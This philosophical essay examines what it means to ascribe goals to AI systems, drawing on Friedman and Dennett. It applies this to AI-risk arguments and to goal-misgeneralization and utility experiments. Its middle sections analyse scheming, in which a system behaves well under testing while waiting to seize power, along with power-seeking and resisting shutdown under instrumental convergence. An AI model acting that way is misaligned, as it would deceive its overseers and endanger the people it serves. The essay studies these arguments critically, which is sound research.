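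A utility function that gives 1 to whatever happened and 0 to every alternative fits Oscar, Otto, a leaf and a stone. It also fits someone who chooses between two roads home by tossing a coin. Over 30 days she could take any of 2³⁰ sequences of roads, which is more than a billion, and the function gives 1 only to the sequence she took. The observer has to list all 30 choices to write the function down, so he can't do it until the thirtieth day is over. The function doesn't help him predict her choice on the next day, and whichever road she takes, a new function will fit all 31 choices.

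A useful ascription lets us describe behaviour more briefly. Suppose that a driver takes road B whenever the radio puts the chance of a clear road above 2/3, except on 30 days out of 300. Recording her choices individually takes 300 bits. Someone who knows the rule and has the radio reports needs to list only the exceptions, which takes about 145 bits. Stating the rule also takes some bits, but we state it only once, and the saving grows by about half a bit for each further day the pattern continues. The function that gives 1 to her actual history never saves anything, because it only restates her choices in a different notation.

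Statements of this kind belong to the part of a theory that Friedman calls a language, or filing system, which consists of tautologies. Economists file the causes of price changes under "supply" and "demand". This is useful in a shop, where the sellers and the buyers are different people, but much less useful on a stock market, where a rumour of higher taxes on profits affects both shareholders and potential buyers and so can be filed under either heading. "Belief" and "desire" can become headings like these. We can file the boy's missing two cents under his beliefs about quarters or his desire for money, and neither entry is wrong until something else he does depends on it.

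Friedman accepts that economists need such a language, but he wants a science to make predictions that are "not truistic" about things nobody has yet observed. He thinks economists retreated into tautologies because their substantive hypotheses were hard to test.

### The lectern

Dennett raises the same problem for his own view. In a lecture, he remarks that we could treat the lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Such an agent should stay put, and the lectern does. If this makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

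Dennett answers that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We knew it would do nothing, and we "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit". With people, animals and chess computers, ascribing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

Suppose someone pushes the lectern into a corner. If it wanted to be in the middle of the room, it should try to get back, but it stays where it is. We can then say that it now believes the corner is the centre of the civilized world, where it wants to be. Since we can say the same wherever anyone pushes it, the ascription rules out no position.

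But Dennett's answer has a gap, because it depends on what we already knew. Nozick's Martian physicists already know what people will do, so by this test our beliefs would be as empty to them as the lectern's are to us. Dennett can't accept that, since he holds that belief is an objective matter. A better answer uses his account of real patterns. "It stays where it is until something moves it" is shorter than any story about the lectern's beliefs and predicts just as much. For people, nobody has a description that is shorter than the intentional one and predicts as well, and the Martians' physical description is enormously longer. Bennett would reject the lectern because ascribing a desire to it does not unify anything that we would otherwise have to explain separately. He complains that Dennett explains this advantage of intentional concepts very well but does not make it a condition for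 using them.

### Conditions that exclude empty ascriptions

Friedman and Dennett can agree on what an ascription needs if it is to tell us something. The predictor has to settle the beliefs and goals before he knows what the system will do. They have to be simpler than the behaviour they summarize. And he has to try them on new cases, in which they could turn out to be wrong. None of these conditions is enough without the others:

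| Ascription | Settled beforehand? | Simpler than the behaviour? | Can a new case contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility of 1 for the actual history | No | No | No |
| The lectern wants to stay at the centre | No | Yes | No, if we may keep moving the centre |
| A horoscope | Yes | Yes | No, if it is vague enough |
| The boy knows the price and wants to give the right change | Yes | Yes | Yes, and one did |

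The horoscope is Dennett's example of a bad strategy. An astrologer commits himself in advance, from no more than the date and hour of someone's birth, but his prophecy may be so vague that almost any event confirms it. (Dennett says that if astrology did work on some people, we could call them "astrological systems". As far as we know, there are none.)

The requirement to settle the ascription beforehand still allows revision. Friedman gives the example of a tax on a product that raises its price by exactly the amount of the tax. One explanation is that sellers will supply any quantity at a constant price. Another is that they need a higher price to supply more, and demand happened to shift by just enough to hide this. Suppose the price was $10, buyers purchase 200 − 10P units at a price of P dollars, and a $1 tax raises the price to $11. On the constant-price explanation, sales should fall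 from 100 units to 90. An economist who expected a smaller price rise can add 10 units to the demand at every price, but must then predict that sales stayed at 100. The revised hypothesis was made after the event, but it is not empty, because the sales figures can contradict it.

Friedman's economist can settle on a goal in advance more easily than Dennett's predictor can. She ascribes the same goal to every firm and can compare it with figures for costs and demand. Dennett's predictor has to work out what a system ought to believe and want, and Stich doubts that this question usually has an answer. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying past, or only that food is, or that if it flicks its tongue, something tasty will end up in its mouth.

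Stich is right that the idea of rationality does not settle which beliefs to ascribe to the frog. Suppose someone dangles a pellet in front of it and it flicks its tongue. One observer says the frog falsely believes that the pellet is an insect, and another says it correctly believes that something small is moving. Both can explain the flick. But before the pellet appeared, an observer who credited the frog with beliefs about insects, and with eyes good enough to recognize them, would have had to predict that it would leave the pellet alone.

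## Which position arguments about AI risk rely on

Anyone can test whether a frog has beliefs about insects by dangling a pellet in front of it. But people who argue about the risks of advanced AI ascribe goals to systems nobody has built, or predict what existing systems would do in situations nobody has observed. The most important of these situations is one in which an AI system could take power from people, and nobody can safely test what it would do then.

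Each argument has a premise that ascribes goals to an AI system, and Friedman, Dennett and the mentalists would want different evidence for it. Friedman would ask whether the system behaves as if it had the goal in the range of conditions tested. Dennett would ask whether ascribing the goal predicts the system's behaviour across many kinds of situation. A mentalist would ask whether something inside the system plays the role of the goal and produces the behaviour.

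### Coherence arguments

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early coherence argument about AI in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea from 2015. As Tarsney (2025) summarizes the reasoning in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agents that don't maximize expected utility are open to sure losses, and the process that optimizes an AI system will penalize those losses until they disappear. The argument concludes that we can represent any sufficiently optimized agent as an expected utility maximizer.

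Suppose a program that rents storage for a company prefers warehouse X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and will pay $1 to move to a warehouse it prefers. If it starts in Z, a dealer can move it to Y, then to X, then back to Z. The program has then paid $3 to end up where it started, and the dealer can do the same again.

The mathematical basis is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents as one answer to why we should expect agents to maximize utility. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write L ≽ M if the agent likes L at least as much as M. The axioms are:

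- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a p chance of A to a p chance of B, when the rest of the probability goes to the same C in both cases.

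If the agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σₓ L(x) u(x) ≥ Σₓ M(x) u(x)

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x. The agent then behaves as if it were maximizing the expectation of u. The theorem doesn't require it to calculate anything, so the wording is Friedman's.

To reach a conclusion about AI, we need four steps:

1. An agent that breaks one of the axioms is open to sure losses.
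2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to sure losses.
3. So advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility. (This step ascribes goals.)
4. Knowing this helps us to predict what they will do.

The first step fails for continuity, because an agent can violate that axiom without being open to a sure loss. Suppose a program will accept no risk of fire in its warehouse, however small, for any gain. A dealer can charge it $1 to remove a one in ten chance of a fire, and another $1 to remove a one in a billion chance. The spending is extravagant, but the program gets something it values for each dollar, so it has not suffered a sure loss. Philosophers also dispute whether agents with incomplete preferences are open to sure losses.

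The second step is doubtful because a sure loss requires someone to inflict it. The dealer has to know the program's preferences, have the right warehouses and want to cheat it. A dealer who wants to cheat it can also lie about the damp in warehouse Y, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the program against lies. Company boards that vote by majority can have circular preferences, as Guala's university committee does, and they survive in competitive markets. Greater intelligence may not make an agent fit the axioms better either, since psychologists have found that many animals fit them better than people do.

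Fitting the axioms can also take a lot of computation. *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. If a program has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. A program could take shortcuts, but then it would only approximate a maximizer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites the philosopher Adam Bales's argument that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have considerable disadvantages and only limited benefits.

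These objections don't rule out a weaker claim, that training probably pushes AI systems towards coherent choices in the situations they often encounter, especially where someone would exploit their mistakes. But this argument relies on selection, which gives us little reason to expect coherence in situations that never arose in training.

The fourth step fails without a further assumption, because we can always find a utility function that fits what a system does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point against coherence arguments in 2018. Even the program that lost $3 was maximizing utility if its utility function favored Y on Monday, X on Tuesday and Z on Wednesday. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that we can infer little from expected utility theory alone about the goals advanced systems will pursue, and that we have to restrict the possible utility functions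 first.

Friedman's economist specifies the goal, which is the highest returns, but the coherence argument doesn't. Someone has to infer the goal from knowledge of how developers train the system, and the predictions then come mostly from that knowledge. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance, which suggests that we don't yet have one.

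### Instrumental convergence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some things, such as resources and survival, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a system whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so after somebody switches it off. This argument offers a way to predict an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. Most later versions treat resources, survival and similar aids as forms of power.

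The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built a longer argument on this idea. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its premises, which are claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic. (This premise ascribes goals.)
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. (This premise adds that the goals will be ones we don't want.)
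4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. They will end up disempowering humanity entirely.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith calls a system agentic if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Friedman's as-if rationality doesn't require plans or models, so it applies even to a leaf, which behaves as if it had an objective.

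Thorstad objects that Bostrom conflates two claims, that power would help agents achieve many goals and that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe depends on the even stronger claim that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

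An AI system's goals could be slightly wrong without leading to anything like this. In Thorstad's example, a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but the danger depends on how much it cares about other things. Suppose it gives each extra cup a value of 1 and human control of the world a value of a trillion. If taking control would get eight billion people to drink one more cup a day, the tea would outweigh human control after 125 days. If the system stopped caring about tea after the first million cups, this would never happen. Thorstad calls the first kind of case "rapid swamping" and asks for evidence that developers will build systems like that. So we have to ascribe roughly the right weights as well as a goal, and expect those weights to hold at a scale where nobody has tested the system.

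Thorstad's evidence that this won't happen is weaker than his analysis. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This shows that a vague instruction need not produce a monstrous plan. But the answer concerns an imaginary situation, and Friedman would compare it to an octogenarian's explanation of why he has lived so long. Thorstad also notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us.

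### What follows from not knowing the goal

Tarsney tries to prove the part of the convergence claim he thinks is right. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, though he is sceptical of the coherence argument for this assumption. Because we don't know the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another, and asks which options it will probably choose.

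Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to outcome 1, or right, where it can then choose between outcomes 2 and 3. If each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it turns right is 2/3. With nine outcomes on the right, the chance would be 9/10. An agent that lets someone switch it off usually gives up a choice among many outcomes for just one.

Tarsney proves results for different definitions of power, and we can describe them by the lotteries that an agent could bring about in each position:

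| Position A gives more power than position B because | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | It is more likely to choose A than B |
| A extends the range of lotteries in every direction | It almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers a set at least as large as B's if we relabel the outcomes, and perhaps larger | It is at least as likely to choose A as B |

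An agent may also take a risk to get more power. If its best prospect from position B is worth 0.6 and its best prospect from A is worth 0.8, it will risk an outcome worth nothing to reach A as long as the chance of that outcome is below 25%. At 25%, the gamble is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, the same as staying at B. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to information. If information is free, an agent can always ignore it, so getting it never reduces the agent's set of available lotteries.

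Real choices usually involve giving something up. An agent that takes a job in Paris gains some options and loses others, and which set is larger may depend on what it cares about. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. So in many situations, knowing that power is convergent doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. It helps more if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such an agent would have to give up very little.

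Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also assigns an agent's desires at random, and finds some weaker tendencies. The agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave it more options later. He finds no bias towards the other things on Bostrom's list, such as resources, and thinks his results support Bostrom's conclusion weakly at best.

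We can work out the size of the first bias in a small case. Suppose an agent has three options. One leads to a certain outcome, and each of the others is an even gamble between two outcomes. All five outcomes are different, and we draw the agent's utility for each from the same bell curve. A gamble averages two utilities, so its expected utility is less likely to be very high or very low. The certain option is then best about 37% of the time, and each gamble about 32%. Without the bias, each would be best a third of the time. A bias this small would not justify a confident forecast.

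*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* questions even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone might think this because, if a program that designs bridges came to care only about tunnels, it would stop working on bridges but would have no goal that this failure frustrated. But the argument is less convincing if the program foresees the change while it still cares about bridges and could easily prevent it.

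*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two accounts of what it means for power to promote a goal. Power might raise the probability that the agent achieves the goal, or it might fit the goal in some suitable way. The paper argues that neither account supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

A more basic problem with drawing goals at random is that developers don't do this. They train a system to do particular things, and its goals will reflect that training, though perhaps badly. We could base our expectations on a random draw if we knew nothing about the system, but anyone using the intentional stance relies on knowing roughly what it ought to want.

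Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who have estimated the chance that humanity survives AI, accept that the strength of convergence arguments is unsettled. They suggest adding assumptions about the environment. If people constantly destroy and replace AI systems and frustrate most of their goals, the systems' desire for self-preservation or power is more likely to end in catastrophe. They only need the convergence argument to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points, which is a more modest use of it than Bostrom's.

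The convergence argument doesn't need to assume that an AI system has an inner objective. Tarsney's proofs apply to any system whose choices fit a utility function, so a behavioural pattern is enough. But the pattern has to continue when the system has a chance at great power. The proofs assume that it will, so they can't be used as a reason to expect it.

### An objective inside the system

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues offered a definition that does look inside. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Their concern is that training might produce a system of this kind whose objective differs from the one the developers trained it on. The argument runs roughly as follows:

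1. Developers train a system by rewarding good performance on some measure.
2. Training sometimes produces a system that searches for actions that score well on an objective of its own. (This premise ascribes goals.)
3. That objective can differ from the developers' measure and still lead to good performance during training.
4. In new conditions, the system will pursue its own objective competently, even where the developers' measure would recommend something else.

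Competition selects for profit, but the baker who adds $2 to the cost of every loaf isn't aiming for profit. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a different baker, one who carefully calculates how to maximize something else, such as the number of loaves sold, and has so far also earned good profits by doing so.

This argument relies on mentalism. A system that had only learned useful habits could behave the same way in training, but it would not satisfy the definition, and we should expect it to fail differently. If the surroundings change, the baker with the habit will probably make a clumsy mistake, while the baker who maximizes sales will find a clever way to sell more bread at a loss.

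Looking inside a system also helps when we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the goal is odd or the reasoning is bad, as with the boy at the lemonade stand. If we could find the objective and the search separately, we could tell which one caused the behaviour.

However, the condition "explicitly represented" is hard to apply. Nobody can say with confidence what is explicitly represented in a human brain, though people certainly pursue goals. If human goals are spread across many brain processes, with no separate part that scores plans, then people wouldn't be optimizers by this definition, yet they have driven other species to extinction. Dennett expected only a loose match between beliefs and brain states, and a risk argument could work with a match that loose. The argument would require something inside the system that tracks progress towards the goal and adjusts its actions to new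 circumstances, but not an explicitly represented objective.

### Scheming

An AI system schemes if it behaves well in training and testing because it expects this to help it gain power later. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond its training and that its developers don't want it to have. (This premise ascribes goals.)
2. It understands that its developers are training or testing it, and that they will change or restrict it if it behaves badly.
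3. It therefore acts as if it had the goal its developers want.
4. It will act on its real goal when it has a good enough opportunity.

In his later work on scheming, Carlsmith makes the background assumption that we can predict certain advanced AI systems well by treating them as if they pursued goals and reasoned about how to achieve them. This sounds like Friedman or Dennett. But in his argument, Carlsmith also distinguishes the goal a system displays from the goal it has, and a position based only on tested behaviour cannot draw that distinction.

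Suppose a system has answered a million test questions honestly. One hypothesis is that it wants to be honest, and another is that it wants power and is waiting for a chance to take it. Both predict all of its answers, so Friedman's usual method leaves only simplicity as a reason to choose between them, and simplicity favours honesty. He would rightly say that the honesty hypothesis is valid in conditions like those of the tests, but a developer wants to know how the system will behave in different conditions.

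Dennett can go further because his pattern includes behaviour we haven't seen yet. If a system would betray its developers as soon as it could get away with it, the best interpretation has to include that disposition. So a system can be a schemer because of its dispositions, before it does anything wrong. The Martian operator who pretends to be a dentist in Leeds is a similar case.

Dennett's answer is weaker if the opportunity never arises, or if it arises only once and by then it is too late for anyone to learn from it. His answer explains what makes the system a schemer but offers no practical way to find one. Mentalists can explain the case more easily, since they can say that the system represents one goal and displays another. Someone could then look for the hidden goal before the opportunity comes. Cappelen and colleagues cite recent experiments in which models behaved in ways that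 resemble scheming.

### What "wanting" means in Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a bleaker conclusion in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say, roughly, that an AI "wants" an outcome if it behaves as something that wanted it would, steering towards it and getting round obstacles. They don't claim that the AI has feelings. A chess program wants to win in this sense because it defends its pieces and exploits mistakes against any opponent.

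Here is a simplified version of their argument:

1. Developers train AI systems to succeed at difficult tasks.
2. Steering persistently towards outcomes helps a system to succeed, so training produces systems that do this. (This premise ascribes goals.)
3. Training does not control precisely which outcomes a system will steer towards.
4. A system far more capable than people would steer the world towards outcomes that leave no room for them.

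Their definition is behavioural, so it avoids pointless disputes about whether a machine could really want anything. It also has more content than a utility function fitted after the event, because it lets us make predictions. If someone blocks the program's attack on one side of the board and it switches to the other side, we could have predicted the switch from the goal we ascribed to it.

The third premise is harder to interpret. If "wants X" only describes where a system has steered so far, then during training it wanted what the developers rewarded, and there is no gap between what they trained for and what they got. To say that it wanted something else, we have to mean either that it would steer elsewhere in other conditions, which is Dennett's reading, or that something inside it was already aimed elsewhere, which is the mentalist's. The argument is compatible with either reading,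 but it needs a claim about how training shapes a system, which its definition of wanting doesn't include.

### Whether the intentional stance can be a foundation

AI safety researchers have debated how much the intentional stance can support. Some recommend asking how well we can predict an AI system by treating it as an agent, instead of asking whether it really is one. In their view, if treating it as an agent is the best available way to predict it, then it is an agent in the only sense that matters, and how it works inside is secondary.

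Critics accept the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but deny that an argument about risk could be based on it. Such arguments predict that a system will do something new that leads to human extinction. If agency just means that the stance predicts a system reliably, we still need a reason to expect the stance to work in the new situation, since none of the situations we have observed involved human extinction. The critics say that this reason must come from another source, such as the system's mechanism, trends in experiments or knowledge of what kinds of solution training tends to find.

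Defenders reply that the stance also applies to situations we haven't yet observed. We can require the beliefs and goals we ascribe to a system to hold in new situations, and to find ones that do, we will want them to reflect the causes of its behaviour as closely as possible. On this account, the stance defines what we are looking for, and facts about how AI systems work give us reason to believe we have found it. At least one critic agreed with this.

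The two sides are closer than they first appear, and the critics are right about the evidence. The reply resembles the argument from Dennett's improved thermostat, but it relies less on Dennett's position and more on mentalism. If we choose one ascription over another because it matches the machinery better, we are treating the machinery as evidence about the goal. Dennett can accept this as long as the goal is still a pattern in behaviour.

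The intentional stance is also harder to apply to AI because Dennett's list of the desires that people ought to have doesn't tell us what a neural network wants. We can list what its developers wanted, but the risk arguments are about whether it wants the same things. Expected utility theory leaves the goal open, while under the intentional stance we infer it from background knowledge, and under Hubinger's definition we look for it inside the system. We have less background knowledge about a new kind of system than about people, so we have more reason to look inside it.

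### Philosophers who ascribe goals to current systems

Some philosophers think that present AI systems already have goals. Dung argues for this in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, partly on Dennett's grounds. On his account, a system has a minimal kind of goal if it seeks certain states in many different situations and maintains them against disturbance, and if ascribing the goal helps us to predict, understand or control the system. He thinks chess programs have such goals but pocket calculators don't, because saying that a calculator wants to calculate correctly adds nothing to our predictions. He also says we can best predict sufficiently complex language models by ascribing to them the goal of predicting text accurately.

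That last example shows how much the choice of goal matters. It fits a model trained only to continue text. Developers usually train such a model further to be helpful and to refuse some requests, and "it wants to help the user" may then predict its answers better. Neither ascription obviously lets us predict what the model would do with a company's bank account.

Dung also describes a higher grade of goal-directedness, in which a system represents the value of different outcomes and how its actions bring them about, and uses both to choose what to do. A system with habitual control has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, but doesn't represent the outcome. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to turn left at the post office, and its destination is moved to a street on the right. A robot with habitual control will keep turning left until it learns from new failures. A robot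 that represents the destination can change its route at once, so knowing which kind of control a system has would help us predict its behavior in new circumstances.

The other dimensions of agency in Dung's account are autonomy, efficacy, planning and acting for reasons. Acting for reasons requires beliefs that the system can combine and revise in light of evidence. Dung proposes that it also requires an ability to reflect on those reasons. Block's machine would not meet the first requirement, because it never combines its stored strings. Dung thought that a language model that only produces text lacked efficacy, because a person had to act on its words. Tarsney describes how developers have since built language models into larger systems that make a plan, carry it out automatically and revise it in response to feedback.

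Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the stronger view that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems, including current language models, are full-blown cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Cappelen and colleagues mention this view in a footnote and add that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals quite literally. Cappelen and Dever hold that a system's environment partly determines what its goals are about, as being connected to a boiler or a water tank does for Dennett's thermostat. If so, a system might have a goal about simulated money in a test and a goal about real money when deployed, without any change inside it.

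The risk from AI is no greater if AI systems literally have goals. A system's desires may be kind, and a system without desires may still wreck a power grid by following a habit. The literal view matters mainly because it justifies looking for mental states that cause a system's behavior, which could let us predict what it will do.

The table sets out how far each position can support each argument, and where the argument has to move from one position to another.

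| Argument | Friedman: good prediction in a tested range | Dennett: a pattern across many situations | Mentalism: an inner state that causes the behaviour | Where the argument changes position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Enough for "behaves as if it maximized utility" in familiar conditions | Needed to predict choices in new conditions | Not needed, though it could help to identify the goal | When it goes from fitting some utility function to predicting what the system will do |
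| Instrumental convergence | Not enough, since the chance to take great power lies outside the tested range | Enough, if the pattern holds when the stakes are high | Not needed for the proofs, but Carlsmith's planning systems use models of the world | When it goes from "power would be useful" to "the system will pursue it" |
| Learned optimization | Not enough | Not enough for the definition, though a loose inner match might do for the risk | Needed, because the definition requires a represented objective | It doesn't, unless we relax the definition |
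| Scheming | Not enough, since a schemer and an honest system pass the same tests | Enough to say what a schemer is, if it would behave differently given the chance | Needed to find one before it acts | When it goes from goals as predictive devices to a real goal behind a displayed one |
| Yudkowsky and Soares on wanting | Enough for calling a chess program's play "wanting to win" | Needed to say that a system would steer elsewhere in new conditions | Offers one explanation of why it would | When it goes from how a system steers now to what training has really made it want |

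## Tests of ascribed goals in AI systems

Researchers can test a goal they have ascribed to an AI system by changing the rules of a video game, or by offering the system a choice it hasn't met before, and seeing whether the goal still predicts what the system does. These tests stop short of giving the system a real chance to take power.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on several games, including CoinRun. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. An observer could say that the agent wanted to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level. Both goals fitted everything it had done, just as a fixed mark-up and profit maximization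 can both fit a firm's prices until demand changes.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The experimenters thought the standard agent might have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

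Another of Langosco's agents earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Dennett's rule, to ascribe the desires a system ought to have, does not help here, because the training reward fit both a liking for yellow things and a liking for lines.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training but twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. An observer who assumed it wanted keys only to open chests would have expected it to stop collecting sooner.

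These results support Friedman's point that we have to find a hypothesis's range of validity by testing. "It wants the coin" was a good hypothesis only for levels with the coin at the end. Training doesn't always leave the goal so uncertain, though. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, an agent that had trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere in the level.

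### What the agent valued

A mentalist would want to know whether anything inside the agent matched the goal ascribed to it. In Langosco's agents, the obvious place to look was the critic, which estimated how much reward to expect from each situation, while a separate part chose the moves. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. These estimates were consistent with the agents' behaviour.

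The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end. The researchers made the wall passable to distinguish going to the wall from going right. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas an agent acting on the critic's estimates would have stopped there or come back. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to a wrong prediction, while predicting that it moves right would have been correct.

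I don't think this refutes mentalism. The critic helps train the part that chooses moves, but it doesn't choose them, so it doesn't play the role of a preference. The result does show that something inside a system can look very much like its goal without guiding its behavior. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not address whether the agent searches through possible plans, as Hubinger's definition of an optimizer requires.

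### Agent or device?

A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is pursuing some goal. Langosco and colleagues took their test for this from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. *Agents and Devices* compares two ways to describe a system. A "device" description gives the system's response to each input, while an "agent" description gives the system a goal and predicts that it will usually take one of the best steps towards that goal.

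Let M_d be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and M_g the probability if it is an agent. Each is an average over many possible devices or goals, with weights that the observer chooses beforehand. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Because the observer can't pick the goal after seeing the behaviour, this excludes the utility function that gives 1 to whatever happened.

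Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible devices responded only to the cell in front of the triangle and to its last move. We can convert the probabilities into bits, as with Dennett's bar code, so that a lower number means a shorter description:

| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Better description |
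|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

Each move is one of four, so listing 100 moves takes 200 bits. Neither description of the random triangle is shorter than that list, so the 92% does not show that the triangle is a device. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, which fits Dennett's view that a pattern can survive a lot of error.

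The result also depends on which possibilities the observer considered beforehand. It would be natural to say that the triangle in the second row wants to avoid walls, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description took 44 bits if agents could change their minds and 133 if they couldn't, while the device description took 93. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. Dennett could say that how well each description does is an objective fact, but this fact doesn't determine which list of goals to compare.

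Langosco and colleagues applied Orseau and colleagues' test in their own grid world. A system that reliably went to the wrong place was rated an agent with a probability of 0.9999. For one that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. So the test can distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It is hard to use in larger settings because the observer needs a sensible list of goals and the calculation soon becomes too long. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grid worlds.

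*Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes defining agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Testing for this takes an experiment, whereas Orseau's test uses a record of behaviour. A triangle that always turns at walls would not qualify, because it would keep turning even if turning no longer got it anywhere. The more sceptical *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional, says that there are in general many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. If behaviour can't distinguish them, that is a problem for anyone who wants a yes or no answer, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which interpretation predicts best.

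### Do a language model's choices fit a utility function?

We can ask a language model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then had 23 models choose between pairs of these outcomes.

Because a model may answer differently when the question is repeated, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

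P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, compared with the quarter expected if a model tossed a coin for each pair. Larger models also valued gambles at closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

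They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The result gives some support to the claim in coherence arguments that more capable systems fit the axioms better, at least for this kind of question. But a mentalist would want more evidence, since a model could answer questions about parrots consistently without its answers having any connection to what it does.

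Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they had ascribed to models also predicted the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. The test covered only what the models wrote about hypothetical situations.

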